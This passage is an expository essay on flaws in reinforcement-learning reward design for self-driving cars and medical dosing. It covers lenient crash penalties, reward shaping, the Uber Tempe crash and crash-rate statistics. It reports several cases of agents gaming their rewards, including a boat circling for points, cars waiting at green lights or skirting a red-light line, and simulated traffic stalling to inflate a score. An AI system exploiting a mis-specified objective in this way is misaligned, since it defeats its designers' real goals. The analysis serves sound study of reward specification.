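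Agreement with the new policy was associated with lower mortality about as strongly as agreement with the policies trained on survival or on SOFA and lactate. It was more strongly associated with faster recovery from shock, more days without organ support and lighter treatment. The same pattern appeared, more weakly, in 4,404 patients from a hospital in Amsterdam.

Tan and colleagues stress that these are associations. The result for lighter treatment is especially hard to interpret. The new policy recommends little treatment for milder cases, so patients whose doctors gave much more than it recommended received heavy treatment almost by definition. Many of them were probably also getting worse, which adjusting for their condition at the start would not capture.

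## How many crashes a driving reward permits

A designer can find some faults in a driving reward before training by adding up the score for a few simple trips and checking whether the totals make sense. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) proposed eight checks for reward functions and applied them to published research. Two of the checks concern crashes, and every reward the researchers could score failed at least one of those two.

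### A crash against a parked car

The simpler check compares two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, so the reward function should give it the higher return.

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications and examined ten closely, writing to their authors for missing details. Nine of the ten rewards could score both trips, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher. The table gives the estimated returns without discounting, calculated from the reward formulas and not from the behavior of trained cars.

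| Driving task | Crash halfway | Parked | Full trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, original reward of the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, starting from imitation of humans | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Town driving from camera images | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway overtaking | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
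| Racing video game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Intersection with a blocked view | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(For the crowd, the paper prints a crash return of −515.71, which leaves out the effect of speed. The value above matches the rest of its calculation.)

In most of the seven failures, the reward for progress is much larger than the penalty for a crash. At the roundabout, the car gains about 5 points every tenth of a second and loses 10 for a collision, so a fifth of a second of driving offsets the penalty. The original CARLA reward gives 1 point per metre and, as Knox and colleagues describe it, subtracts at most 0.00002 points for collision damage. This is so small that the designers may have had larger units of damage in mind, but the penalty would have to exceed 500 points to change the result. The reward with a motion planner fails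 for a different reason, which is that it subtracts points at every step for driving below the desired speed, so a parked car scores very badly.

Most of the original papers used discounting in training, but discounting would not fix a reward that scores a drive ending in a crash above staying parked, which scores zero. The crash comes at the end of the drive, so discounting shrinks its penalty more than it shrinks the points collected on the way.

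### The crash rate at which driving breaks even

The rewards for the intersection and the crowd passed the parked-car check. To find out how many crashes they allow, Knox and colleagues add a trip in which the car reaches its destination. They then calculate the share of successful trips, p, at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

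G is the return of a trip, and p is the *indifference point*. A policy with a success rate above p scores better than a parked car, no matter how many people it hits on the other trips.

Suppose a reward gives 1 point per kilometre, subtracts 100 for a crash and gives a parked car 0. On a 10 km trip, success is worth 10 points and a crash halfway is worth 5 − 100 = −95. The equation becomes

0 = 10p − 95(1 − p)

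so p = 95/105, or about 0.905. That is 9.5 successful trips for every crash. The car covers 95 km on those trips and another 5 km before it crashes, which makes one crash per 100 km.

The answer equals the penalty divided by the reward per kilometre, and this is no accident. With a reward of w per kilometre, a trip of L kilometres and a penalty of C,

successful trips per crash = (C − wL/2) / (wL) = C/(wL) − 1/2

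Adding the half trip before the crash and multiplying by L gives

distance per crash = C/w

The crash penalty a designer needs does not depend on the length of the trip. A designer who gives 1 point per kilometre and wants no more than one crash per 500,000 km needs a penalty of at least 500,000 points.

The same reward can pass the parked-car check on short trips and fail it on long ones. With a penalty of 100, a car that crashes halfway through a 300 km trip has collected 150 points, so it finishes 50 points ahead of the parked car. The reward fails the check on any trip longer than 200 km.

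For the intersection reward, p is 0.835, so driving earns more reward than parking even if the car crashes on almost one attempt in six, or once every 110 metres. The crowd reward is the strictest of the nine, breaking even at one crash per 1.02 km.

Knox and colleagues compared these distances with police-reported crashes in the United States. As a very low standard, they used the crash risk of drivers aged 16 to 17, multiplied by 37, an estimate of how much drunkenness raises it. All nine rewards permit crashes at least as often as that. Even the crowd reward permits about 2,000 times the drunk teenagers' crash rate, which implies that the teenagers drive roughly 2,000 km per crash.

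The comparison is unfair to some of the papers. Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards should not apply to the racing game. The car in the crowd moved at 1.35 metres per second, about walking pace, and its crash penalty rises with the square of its speed. If it crashed at 50 km/h and nothing else changed, the reward would break even at about 87 km per crash. That is much stricter, but still less than a twentieth of the distance drunk teenagers drive per crash. The human figures also leave out minor bumps not reported to the police, though these are unlikely to explain a 2,000-fold difference.

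### Good drivers trained on lenient rewards

A lenient reward does not make a policy crash. Under all nine rewards, a full trip scores higher than a crash, so a policy that can avoid crashing without giving up other reward will do so. The driving system Gigaflow, for example, reportedly covered more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. It learned by self-play, in which the policy controls many simulated cars and learns from driving among them.

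In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) used a similar reward to train policies that they hope to run on a real car in Tartu, Estonia. The reward gives 0.25 points for each waypoint, and waypoints are about five seconds apart at the speed limit, or 69 metres at 50 km/h. At the strictest setting, the penalty for a collision at that speed is 2.39 points. Ignoring smaller terms, a policy that crashed once every 660 metres would break even. If Gigaflow's reward penalised crashes about as lightly, its policy drove millions of times farther between crashes than it needed to break even.

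The break-even crash rate matters more when driving safely is slower. Suppose the reward is 1 point per kilometre with a penalty of 100 per crash, and a careful policy covers 50 km in an hour without crashing while a hurried one covers 55 km. The hurried policy scores higher as long as it crashes less than once every 20 hours, or 1,100 km. Better training would not remove this incentive, because the hurried policy has the higher return under this reward.

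Other recent driving rewards are also lenient by the same arithmetic, counting only their main terms:

- *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 point for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.75 for each collision. If a crash stops the car, driving beats parking when at least 43 per cent of trips succeed. But in this simulator a car can carry on after a collision, and one that hits another car and still arrives scores 0.25, more than if it had stayed parked.
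- *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) also gives 1 point for the goal, with a collision penalty that varies at random between simulated drivers. At 10 metres per second the penalty is between 1 and 4 points. If the crash ends the trip, driving breaks even at one crash in two trips under the mildest penalty and one in five under the harshest.
- *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 points for getting through an intersection and subtracts 50 for a collision. On those two terms alone, driving beats parking if more than a third of trips succeed.

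Some of this leniency is deliberate. Sisask and colleagues vary the penalties to fill the simulator with different kinds of drivers, including reckless ones, and switch to the strictest values for testing. In those tests, their better policy collided with vehicles 15 times and with a pedestrian once across three sets of CARLA routes.

It also found a loophole unrelated to the crash penalty. The simulator marks a red light with a line across the car's own lane. In about 16 per cent of 110 inspected red-light violations, the car avoided the red-light penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane.

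Some designers limit how much progress can make up for danger. In *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), a collision cancels all the reward from the surrounding 3.2 seconds of driving and replaces it with −5. Earlier progress still counts, so a long enough drive could end with a positive total reward despite the crash. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses software to search a model of the car and its reward for violations of a stated rule. For example, one rule is that no part of the reward may increase once the car is in an unsafe situation.

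### Would a heavy penalty keep the car parked?

Fixing this with a much larger crash penalty may stop the car from learning to drive. Early in training, a car might crash every 20 km. If it earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 100 per crash, it loses an average of 5 points per kilometre to crashes, so the policy does better by parking, and the car then gets no practice. With a penalty of 10, the average loss is only half a point per kilometre, so the car keeps driving.

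*DriveMind* (2025) provides some evidence for this worry in a comparison of its own method with several earlier rewards. Policies trained on penalty-only rewards ended up barely moving, and another reward with large safety penalties often produced overly cautious driving. The penalty-only rewards have a different problem, though. If nothing rewards progress, parking is often the best policy, and more training would not change that.

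Knox and colleagues accept that a heavy penalty can trap a policy in this way, and suggest two remedies. Training can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or the penalty can start small and rise to its true value as the policy improves. In the example, a designer could use a penalty of 10 until the car manages well over 50 km per crash, then 50 until it manages well over 100 km per crash, and then 100, so that driving stays worthwhile at every stage. If the car never became safe enough for the full penalty, it would rightly end up parked.

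Knox and colleagues also argue against keeping the penalty permanently low. A penalty low enough to keep a beginner driving is too weak for an expert, so a designer who sets it to help learning has to keep changing it as the car improves. The true reward should describe what people want from the car, which does not depend on how well the car currently drives. This argument is convincing, but they did not train any cars to test the remedies.

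Another common remedy is to penalise the car for standing still, but this raises the crash rate that the reward permits. If the parked car in the 10 km example loses 40 points instead of scoring 0, the break-even rate rises from one crash per 100 km to one per 16 km. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a base penalty of 5 for a collision and 3.5 for unnecessary idling. If the idling penalty applies at every step, a short wait could be penalised more than a crash.

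### Putting a price on a crash

A designer who uses a rising penalty must still choose its final value. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that the main safety standards for car software do not define safety in a form that can be used in a reward. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that a designer can add up time, fuel, damage and injuries without inventing a weight for each. The reward for a trip would be the expected change in profit for everyone the trip affects.

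Governments already put a price on deaths. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently uses $14.2 million. This figure reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not the worth of any particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The department's *Economic Values Used in Analyses* also gives an official value for travel time.

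If a trip is worth $1 per kilometre to the passenger and the only cost is deaths, priced at $14.2 million each, driving breaks even at one death per 14.2 million km. The price of a death is uncertain. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) used a central figure of $9.1 million and called for analysts to test $5.2 million and $12.9 million too. Across that range, the permitted death rate would vary by a factor of about 2.5, which is small compared with the errors in the published rewards.

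The value of the trip is harder to set. Under a fixed sum per kilometre, a service that always drops passengers off halfway earns the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues prefer the second service. They add that arriving at a pharmacy is worth far more to someone who needs urgent medicine than to someone who wants a snack, and the car is unlikely to have data on why the passenger is going. Breaking the law is also hard to price, since the penalties include fines, hours in court and sometimes prison.

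Adding up everyone's gains and losses in money can also hide who bears the risk. A faster trip benefits the passenger but may kill a pedestrian. Doing as well as a parked car is also a low standard, because most passengers could ride with a human driver instead.

### The one-second delay in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel. Its braking rules involved a trade-off between safety and smooth driving, but engineers had set them by hand rather than deriving them from a learned reward.

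According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official US accident report, the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second, a design feature Uber called "action suppression".

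Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. The worry was understandable, since other vehicles had hit Uber's self-driving test cars from behind in 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents, though the NTSB does not say that needless braking caused these collisions.

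Uber had also capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which braking could build up at 5 metres per second cubed. Even without the delay, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its full permitted braking, but it had only 1.2 seconds before impact. If the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the system was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually rather than brake as hard as it could to soften the impact. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit her.

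The NTSB mainly blamed the operator rather than the braking rules. She had been looking at her phone, and would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road. The NTSB also listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. The braking rules relied on an attentive operator, and Uber had done too little to make sure that she was paying attention.

Uber later removed the delay, allowed hard braking to soften a collision and let braking build up four times as fast. It reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at up to 25 miles per hour rather than 45. The delay may therefore have prevented few false alarms, at least at low speeds. Volvo, which built the car, also simulated its own emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's system was driving. In the simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, Volvo's system avoided the woman in 17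 of 20 versions of the crash and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

A designer who puts a price on both outcomes can calculate when a car should brake. If needless hard braking costs $100,000, a deliberately high figure, and hitting a pedestrian costs $14.2 million, the car should brake whenever the chance of hitting one is above 0.7 per cent. For a learned policy, the penalties in the reward determine this threshold. The strictest setting that Sisask and colleagues used subtracts 0.1 points for a second of hard braking and 2.39 points for a collision at 50 km/h, so a second of braking to prevent that collision is worthwhile only if the chance of it is above about 4 per cent. The threshold is not written in the reward formula, so a designer who never divided one penalty by the other would not know that they had set it.

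## Rewarding driving habits instead of outcomes

Passengers dislike hard braking, so there is some reason to penalise it directly. But many driving rewards also give points for behaviour that nobody values for its own sake, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. Designers include these points because a centred car usually arrives safely, and because a policy tends to learn faster with feedback at every step than with feedback only at the end of a trip.

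This practice is called *reward shaping*. The designer starts with the true reward, which measures outcomes such as arriving, injuring someone or burning fuel, and adds rewards for behavior that looks helpful. The first of Knox and colleagues' eight checks is for unsafe shaping. They repeat the advice of two standard textbooks to reward what the designer wants achieved and leave the method to the policy.

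The difference between rewarding habits and rewarding outcomes matters when two terms in the reward conflict. If a car burns a little more fuel to avoid a crash, it gives up one outcome for a more important one, and a correctly weighted reward goes up. But a reward that penalises lane changes gives a car a higher score for staying beside a weaving driver, even though moving away would be safer for everyone.

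### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of shaping is safe in this respect. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which expresses how promising the state looks. A step from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor.

Suppose a car starts at home, two steps from its destination, with a junction halfway. Arriving earns 10 points and ends the run, and γ is 0.99. An ordinary progress bonus might add 1 point for every step that brings the car closer and subtract nothing for going back. For potential-based shaping, let the potential be minus the number of steps left, so it is −2 at home, −1 at the junction and 0 at the destination.

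| Policy | True return | With progress bonus | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the destination | 9.9 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| Go back and forth between home and junction | 0 | 50.3 | 2.0 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

Under the progress bonus, the best policy never arrives, because it can keep collecting the same point. Under potential-based shaping, driving to the junction earns 0.99 × (−1) + 2 = 1.01 points, and driving back earns 0.99 × (−2) + 1 = −0.98. Over a whole run, every policy that starts at home gets exactly 2 extra points, so their ranking stays the same. This works for any potential, because whatever a step adds for reaching a state, the next step subtracts for leaving it, so only the potential of the starting state remains, which the policy cannot change.

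The proof requires the potential to be zero wherever a run ends, including at a crash. It also shows only that shaping preserves the true reward's ranking, so if the true reward ranks crashing halfway through a trip above staying parked, the shaped reward will too.

The original reward of the CARLA simulator gives 1 point for each metre the car gets closer to its goal and takes the point back if the car retreats, so driving in circles gains nothing. It treats the oncoming lane the same way. A car that crosses fully into that lane loses 2 points, the value of two metres of progress, and gets them back when it returns, however long it stayed there. Cancelling points like this suits a reward that only hints at how to drive, but a penalty for real danger should remain after the car returns to its lane.

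### How common shaping is

Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 publications they surveyed used shaping, and that another two arguably did. They examined eight of the 13 closely. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward, and none discussed potential-based shaping or any other guarantee. Only two acknowledged using shaping, and only one of those, about a racing game, described a drawback. Its reward made the car stay in the middle of the track, so the car took poor lines through bends.

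Knox and colleagues admit that classifying a term as shaping takes some judgement. One doubtful case is a reward for driving in the right-hand lane when it is clear, which the law requires in some US states. Other terms are harder to defend, such as one reward's penalty for having the turn signal on and the roundabout reward's penalty for turning the steering wheel.

The harm from a habit term depends on its size. The roundabout reward subtracts about 0.04 points per step for a steering angle of 17 degrees and adds 5 for driving at the ideal speed, so the car will still steer. The reward for town driving, where training starts from imitation of humans, is more worrying because it subtracts 100 points for hitting a pedestrian and the same amount for each tenth of a second that the car overlaps the oncoming lane.

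Suppose a car in that task is travelling at 60 km/h, which earns it 60 points per step, and can avoid a pedestrian only by spending two seconds in the oncoming lane. Swerving loses a net 40 points at each of the 20 steps in that lane. With the paper's discount factor of 0.9, the total for swerving is about −280 points, including all the driving that follows. Hitting the pedestrian loses 100 points and ends the run, so it scores higher than swerving. Without discounting, swerving would score higher after another 1.2 seconds of normal driving.

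That calculation needs the reward formula, the time step, the discount factor and the rule for ending a run. Another of the eight checks is whether the description is incomplete. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied in detail, only the one with this reward gave all four details. Readers of the other nine would have had to ask the researchers for the missing information to do the same calculation.

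### Loopholes, missing outcomes and double counting

Knox and colleagues suggest looking for loopholes in a reward by taking a recorded drive that contains something odd, changing it just enough to remove the oddity, and scoring both versions. If the odd version scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. They saw no catastrophic loopholes in the published driving rewards, perhaps because designers had noticed and patched the worst ones.

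Subtler flaws survive in rewards for driving habits. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) retrained Roach, a well-known simulated driver, and found in *CaRL* that it sometimes learned to wait at green lights. Roach's reward includes points for matching a desired speed, which is zero at a red light. If a light is red for 40 seconds and green for 10, a car that never moves has the right speed 80 per cent of the time, with no risk of a crash. Many of the policies eventually stopped waiting at green lights, but they still slowed down as they approached them, presumably to catch the next red.

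A reward can also omit an outcome that matters, such as arrival. A reward for distance alone gives a taxi that always stops halfway the same score as one that completes half its trips. Adding a bonus for arrival, equal to the reward for a full route, would give the second taxi twice the score of the first.

Knox and colleagues compared ten rewards with a list of outcomes they had drawn up, ranging from fuel and vehicle wear to the effects on people outside the car, and found that every reward missed at least one. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* lists nine publications that leave out comfort, and finds that economic factors such as fuel are generally neglected. Two of the rewards it covers have a comfort term that penalises hard braking, which is sometimes the only safe thing to do.

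Double counting is the opposite mistake. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair bills, damage to the car counts twice, while injury to a pedestrian counts once. The designer may then overestimate how much weight the reward gives to the pedestrian relative to the car. The designer can fix this by penalising harm to people and damage to other property separately, and leaving damage to the car to the repair term.

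### Two recent highway rewards

Newer papers still use habit terms. Zhang, Yurtsever and Redmill (2025), in *Extensive Exploration in Complex Traffic Scenarios using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car to get past two slow vehicles on a highway. Their reward is a weighted average of a speed score, a score for keeping to the lane centre and a penalty for steering. The speed score has 94 per cent of the weight:

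| Speed (m/s) | Speed (km/h) | Speed score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 | 0 |
| 10 | 36 | 0.13 |
| 12.5 | 45 | 0.20 |
| 15 | 54 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 58 | 0.37 |
| 17 | 61 | 0.02 |

The target of 54 km/h makes sense in the simulator, where the other cars have a target of 45. On a real highway with traffic at 100 km/h, the same reward would encourage the car to hold 54 and obstruct traffic. Speeding up to 61 to let a lorry merge behind it would score about as badly as driving at 20.

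The reward also counts stopping on the highway as an accident, with the same −10 penalty as a collision. This gives a policy little reason to stop behind a stationary queue rather than drive into it. The lane and steering terms are too small to do much harm. A car that moved half a metre off centre to pass a stranded vehicle would lose only about 0.01 points per step.

In 300 short test runs, a controller that learned to overtake averaged 13.4 m/s and had accidents in 2.33 per cent of runs, or seven accidents in about 100 km. A simpler controller that stayed behind the slow vehicles averaged 10.3 m/s and had no accidents. The overtaking controller earned a much higher average return, 13.2 against 3.3, partly because a 30 per cent increase in speed more than triples the speed score.

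The second reward comes from *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026). The reward is a side issue in the paper, which is about a shield, a program that blocks actions it calculates to be too dangerous. The paper describes the task as reaching the end of the highway as fast as possible without a crash, but the stated reward has no term for speed. On a three-lane road, it is 1 for driving in the right lane, 0.75 for the middle, 0.5 for the left and −1 for a crash.

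If the car collects this reward once a second until the road ends, it earns more by driving slowly. Over one kilometre in the right lane, it would collect 50 points at 20 m/s and about 34 at 29 m/s. Overtaking would lose it points both for leaving the right lane and for arriving sooner, so on a real road it would stay behind the slowest lorry.

The main text of the same paper, however, mentions a positive reward for driving in the leftmost lane. A policy trained on that version might stay in the overtaking lane for the whole journey. The description may be incomplete or contain a mistake, but a reader cannot tell which behaviour the reward encourages. Either version would need reversing in Britain or Japan, where people drive on the left.

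These two rewards fit a pattern described in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*. Most of the rewards it covers add their terms together without weights or with weights set by hand. Many measure progress by speed or distance travelled, so a car can earn reward while driving away from its goal. Fixed target speeds that ignore traffic and weather are also common, and none of the rewards adapts to the driving context. The review's preferred alternative is a rulebook, which ranks rules by priority instead of weighting them, though someone still has to choose the ranking. Under a rulebook, a car may cross a lane marking to avoid hitting a person but may never hit a person to stay in its lane.

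### Tuning by trial and error

Eight research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their driving rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a sum of weighted terms, trained a policy, watched it drive, changed the weights or terms, and repeated this until they were satisfied.

A reward tuned this way may work only with the training method used to tune it. Designers are likely to train the final policy for longer than the trial versions, and other people may reuse the reward with a different algorithm. The average-speed reward at the highway merge shows the risk, since it produced acceptable driving until the networks became large enough to learn to block the ramp.

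Knox and colleagues had found no research on the consequences of designing rewards by trial and error. Some of them then studied those consequences with Serena Booth in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), whose subtitle mentions two problems, overfitting and invalid task specifications. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) cites the study as evidence that the process is laborious and error-prone even for experts.

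Changing a reward after watching the policy it produced is sometimes reasonable. Knox and colleagues accept it when the designer is adjusting a separate shaping term, or when the behaviour reveals something about the goal that the designer had overlooked. The Interstate 24 researchers arguably had the second reason when they extended their reward to include the fuel burned by the cars behind. Changing a weight only because the next policy looks better is harder to justify.

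Language models can now run this loop automatically, but a good final score can still be misleading. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

### Can a car learn without detailed rewards?

The main argument for shaping is that an untrained policy rewarded only when the car arrives may never get there, and so never learn what to do. Early driving research used simple rewards, such as forward speed with the run ending at any infraction. According to Jaeger and colleagues, these worked only without other traffic. Designers then turned to detailed rewards for speed, position and direction.

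Jaeger and colleagues argue that the detail becomes a handicap when training is scaled up. At each step, their own reward is

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

RC is the percentage of the route completed during that step. Each factor p is 1 when the car obeys a soft rule, such as the speed limit, and less than 1 when it breaks the rule. A collision or other major infraction ends the run. T is 1 for a collision or a red-light violation and 0 otherwise. A car can collect at most 100 points, so waiting at a green light gains nothing.

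They compared this reward with Roach's in the CARLA simulator, using a driving score that combines route completion with deductions for infractions. They also varied the batch size, the number of driving steps that training uses for each adjustment of the network:

| Reward | Driving score, batch of 256 | Driving score, batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (detailed) | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL (simple) | 21 | 38 |

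The defenders of detailed rewards are right when batches are small, but with larger batches the Roach policy got stuck not driving at all on many routes. A stationary car can be perfectly centred in its lane and pointing the right way, so it loses reward only on speed. By the end of training, the policy had begun to accelerate but had not yet learned to steer.

The best score with the simple reward is only 4 points above the best with the detailed one, a difference within the variation between training runs. The stronger argument for simplicity is that large batches make it practical to train on far more data. With 300 million steps of driving, training on the simple reward produced a score of 64. The best conventional planner, which follows hand-written rules and has advance information about the test scenarios, scored 73.

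This is good evidence that a policy can learn to drive in traffic without detailed guidance, at least in a simulator that supplies the exact positions of other road users. It is weaker evidence against detailed rewards in general, because the batch-size comparison included only one such reward. The tests also excluded high-speed highway driving, and one of the policy's two main faults was missing highway exits.

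The simple reward also has some of the problems described above. Its soft rules encode some driving habits. It gives no bonus for arrival, and a car that crashed halfway would score 49 points, compared with 0 for one that stayed parked. When Jaeger and colleagues moved to another simulator, nuPlan, where runs continue for 15 seconds even after the car has finished its route, they had to add a bonus for every moment without a major infraction.

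Potential-based shaping gives feedback at every step without changing the best policy. It doesn't settle the dispute, though, because it doesn't guarantee that training will find that policy, and the Roach reward had made it hard to find.

### Training on the test score

Some recent projects avoid designing a reward by using a benchmark's score instead. NAVSIM, a popular benchmark, takes real driving scenes and scores a plan for the next four seconds. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) gives the formula:

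score = NC × DAC × (5EP + 5TTC + 2C) / 12

NC refers to avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC to staying within the drivable area, EP to making progress, TTC to keeping a safe time to collision, and C to comfort.

In results listed by *FPD-Drive* (2026), human drivers score 94.8 out of 100, losing points almost entirely on progress, where they score 87.5. A leading planner scores 93.7 overall, with 90.0 for progress and 99.0 for avoiding collisions, where humans score 100. When the other terms are near their maximum, 2.5 extra points of progress add about 1 point to the total, enough to offset a collision in one scene out of 100. Training a policy on this score would reward driving more assertively than people do.

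That need not happen in practice. *DriveReward* (2026) reports that training on NAVSIM's score, as predicted by a neural network, made several driving models safer but slightly less efficient. However, the models were tested with the same formula used in training, so a better result cannot reveal a fault in the formula. *FlowR2A* (2026) also uses the score for both training and testing. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) adds that the first version of NAVSIM is largely saturated and does not test whether a car can recover after drifting off course. The second version does test recovery, but its score also includes a term for lane keeping, so a model trained on it would again learn a habit.

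*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies two loopholes in another benchmark score, which compares a planned path with up to three paths rated by people. The score checks the car's position only at three and five seconds, so the path can stray between those times without penalty. It also counts only the best match, so a model can learn to copy whichever rated path is easiest. For training, the researchers checked the position every second and averaged over the rated paths, giving higher-rated paths more weight. They kept the official score for the final test.

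*Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) describes a model that controls simulated traffic, an early version of which exploited its score. The researchers measured how well the model responded to a speed setting, and the early version scored very well, mostly by making the cars stall. The researchers exposed the problem by also counting the cars that moved less than 10 centimetres per step.

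## Why these rewards are harder to check than a game score

The researchers caught the stalling cars with a second measurement that was not part of the model's score. A game usually provides such a measurement because it records who won. A designer who writes a reward for a car or an insulin pump has to find one. This is difficult because people disagree about what a good drive or a good treatment is, and the worst outcomes are too rare to count quickly. Nobody should test a doubtful policy on patients, and neither old records nor simulators fully replace such a trial. A reward that follows the goal under ordinary conditions may also stop doing so once a policy optimises it.

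### Agreeing on the score

In the Atari game Riverraid, Pan and colleagues could test their pacifist reward against the game's own score. For the highway and the insulin pump, they had to choose both the reward and the measure to test it against. Booth, Knox and colleagues describe the ideal as a true task metric, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Driving has no such metric, because different people judge success differently. Knox and colleagues say that many groups have an interest in how a car drives, including passengers, pedestrians, residents, manufacturers and regulators, and that the right balance between their interests may differ between regions even for the same car. They found no research on how to measure how well a reward serves these people.

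Game scores can mislead too. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race, but the program found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20 per cent more than human players on average.

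A game's score can be as bad a proxy as any other. But the failure in the boat race was easy to recognise, because everyone agrees that the aim is to finish and watching the boat took almost no effort. Games are easier to check because they have an agreed outcome that anyone can easily observe, though that outcome may not be the score.

Diabetes care comes closer to this than driving does. An international consensus published in 2019 recommends that most adults with type 1 diabetes spend more than 70 per cent of the time in range, less than 4 per cent below 70 mg/dL and less than 1 per cent below 54. Checking a policy against these targets can reveal a bad reward. The policy rewarded only for time in range kept its virtual patient below 72 mg/dL for 6.7 per cent of the time, so it would probably have exceeded the 4 per cent limit.

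However, the targets do not rank the policies that meet all of them, or account for cost. They also measure total time rather than individual events. One per cent of twenty days is almost five hours, so a policy could stay just within the last target and still cause one long overnight low that kills the patient.

Most experiments avoid the disagreement by declaring one formula to be the true reward. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use two such formulas for each task, both taken from Pan and colleagues. One of the highway formulas is average speed, the same formula that led larger networks to block the on-ramp. An experiment like this can show that a method recovers the chosen formula, but it doesn't test whether that formula is a good reward.

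### Counting rare disasters

Even if everyone agreed that crashes were all that mattered, it would take a long time to count them. Suppose a car crashes at random at an average rate of λ per kilometre. The chance that it covers D kilometres without crashing is e^(−λD). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below λ, an engineer needs a crash-free distance so long that a car with that rate would manage it only 5 per cent of the time:

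e^(−λD) = 0.05, so D = 3.0/λ

Showing that a car crashes less than once per million kilometres takes 3 million kilometres without a crash, a result statisticians call the rule of three. One crash raises the required distance to 4.7 million kilometres, and two raise it to 6.3 million. A car averaging 40 km/h would need more than eight years of non-stop driving to cover 3 million kilometres, though a fleet of 100 could do it in a month.

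Comparing two rewards takes far longer. If one policy crashes once per million kilometres and another crashes 20 per cent less often, an engineer would have to drive each about 350 million kilometres for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Changing a weight in the reward and retraining produces a new policy, which the engineer would have to test from the beginning.

The same arithmetic applies to patients. None of the 16 people in the RL-DITR trial for type 2 diabetes had a severe episode of low glucose, but that result is compatible with a true risk as high as 17 per cent over the trial.

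Large fleets can collect enough evidence. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95 per cent lower, with about 3 where human drivers would have had 58.

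These comparisons depend on adjustments. Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo raised the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report. It also gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The human figures exclude freeways.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, supports the main result. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, and estimates that Waymo's cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The second figure ranged from 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute could not calculate a rate for any other company because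 no other company publishes its driverless mileage.

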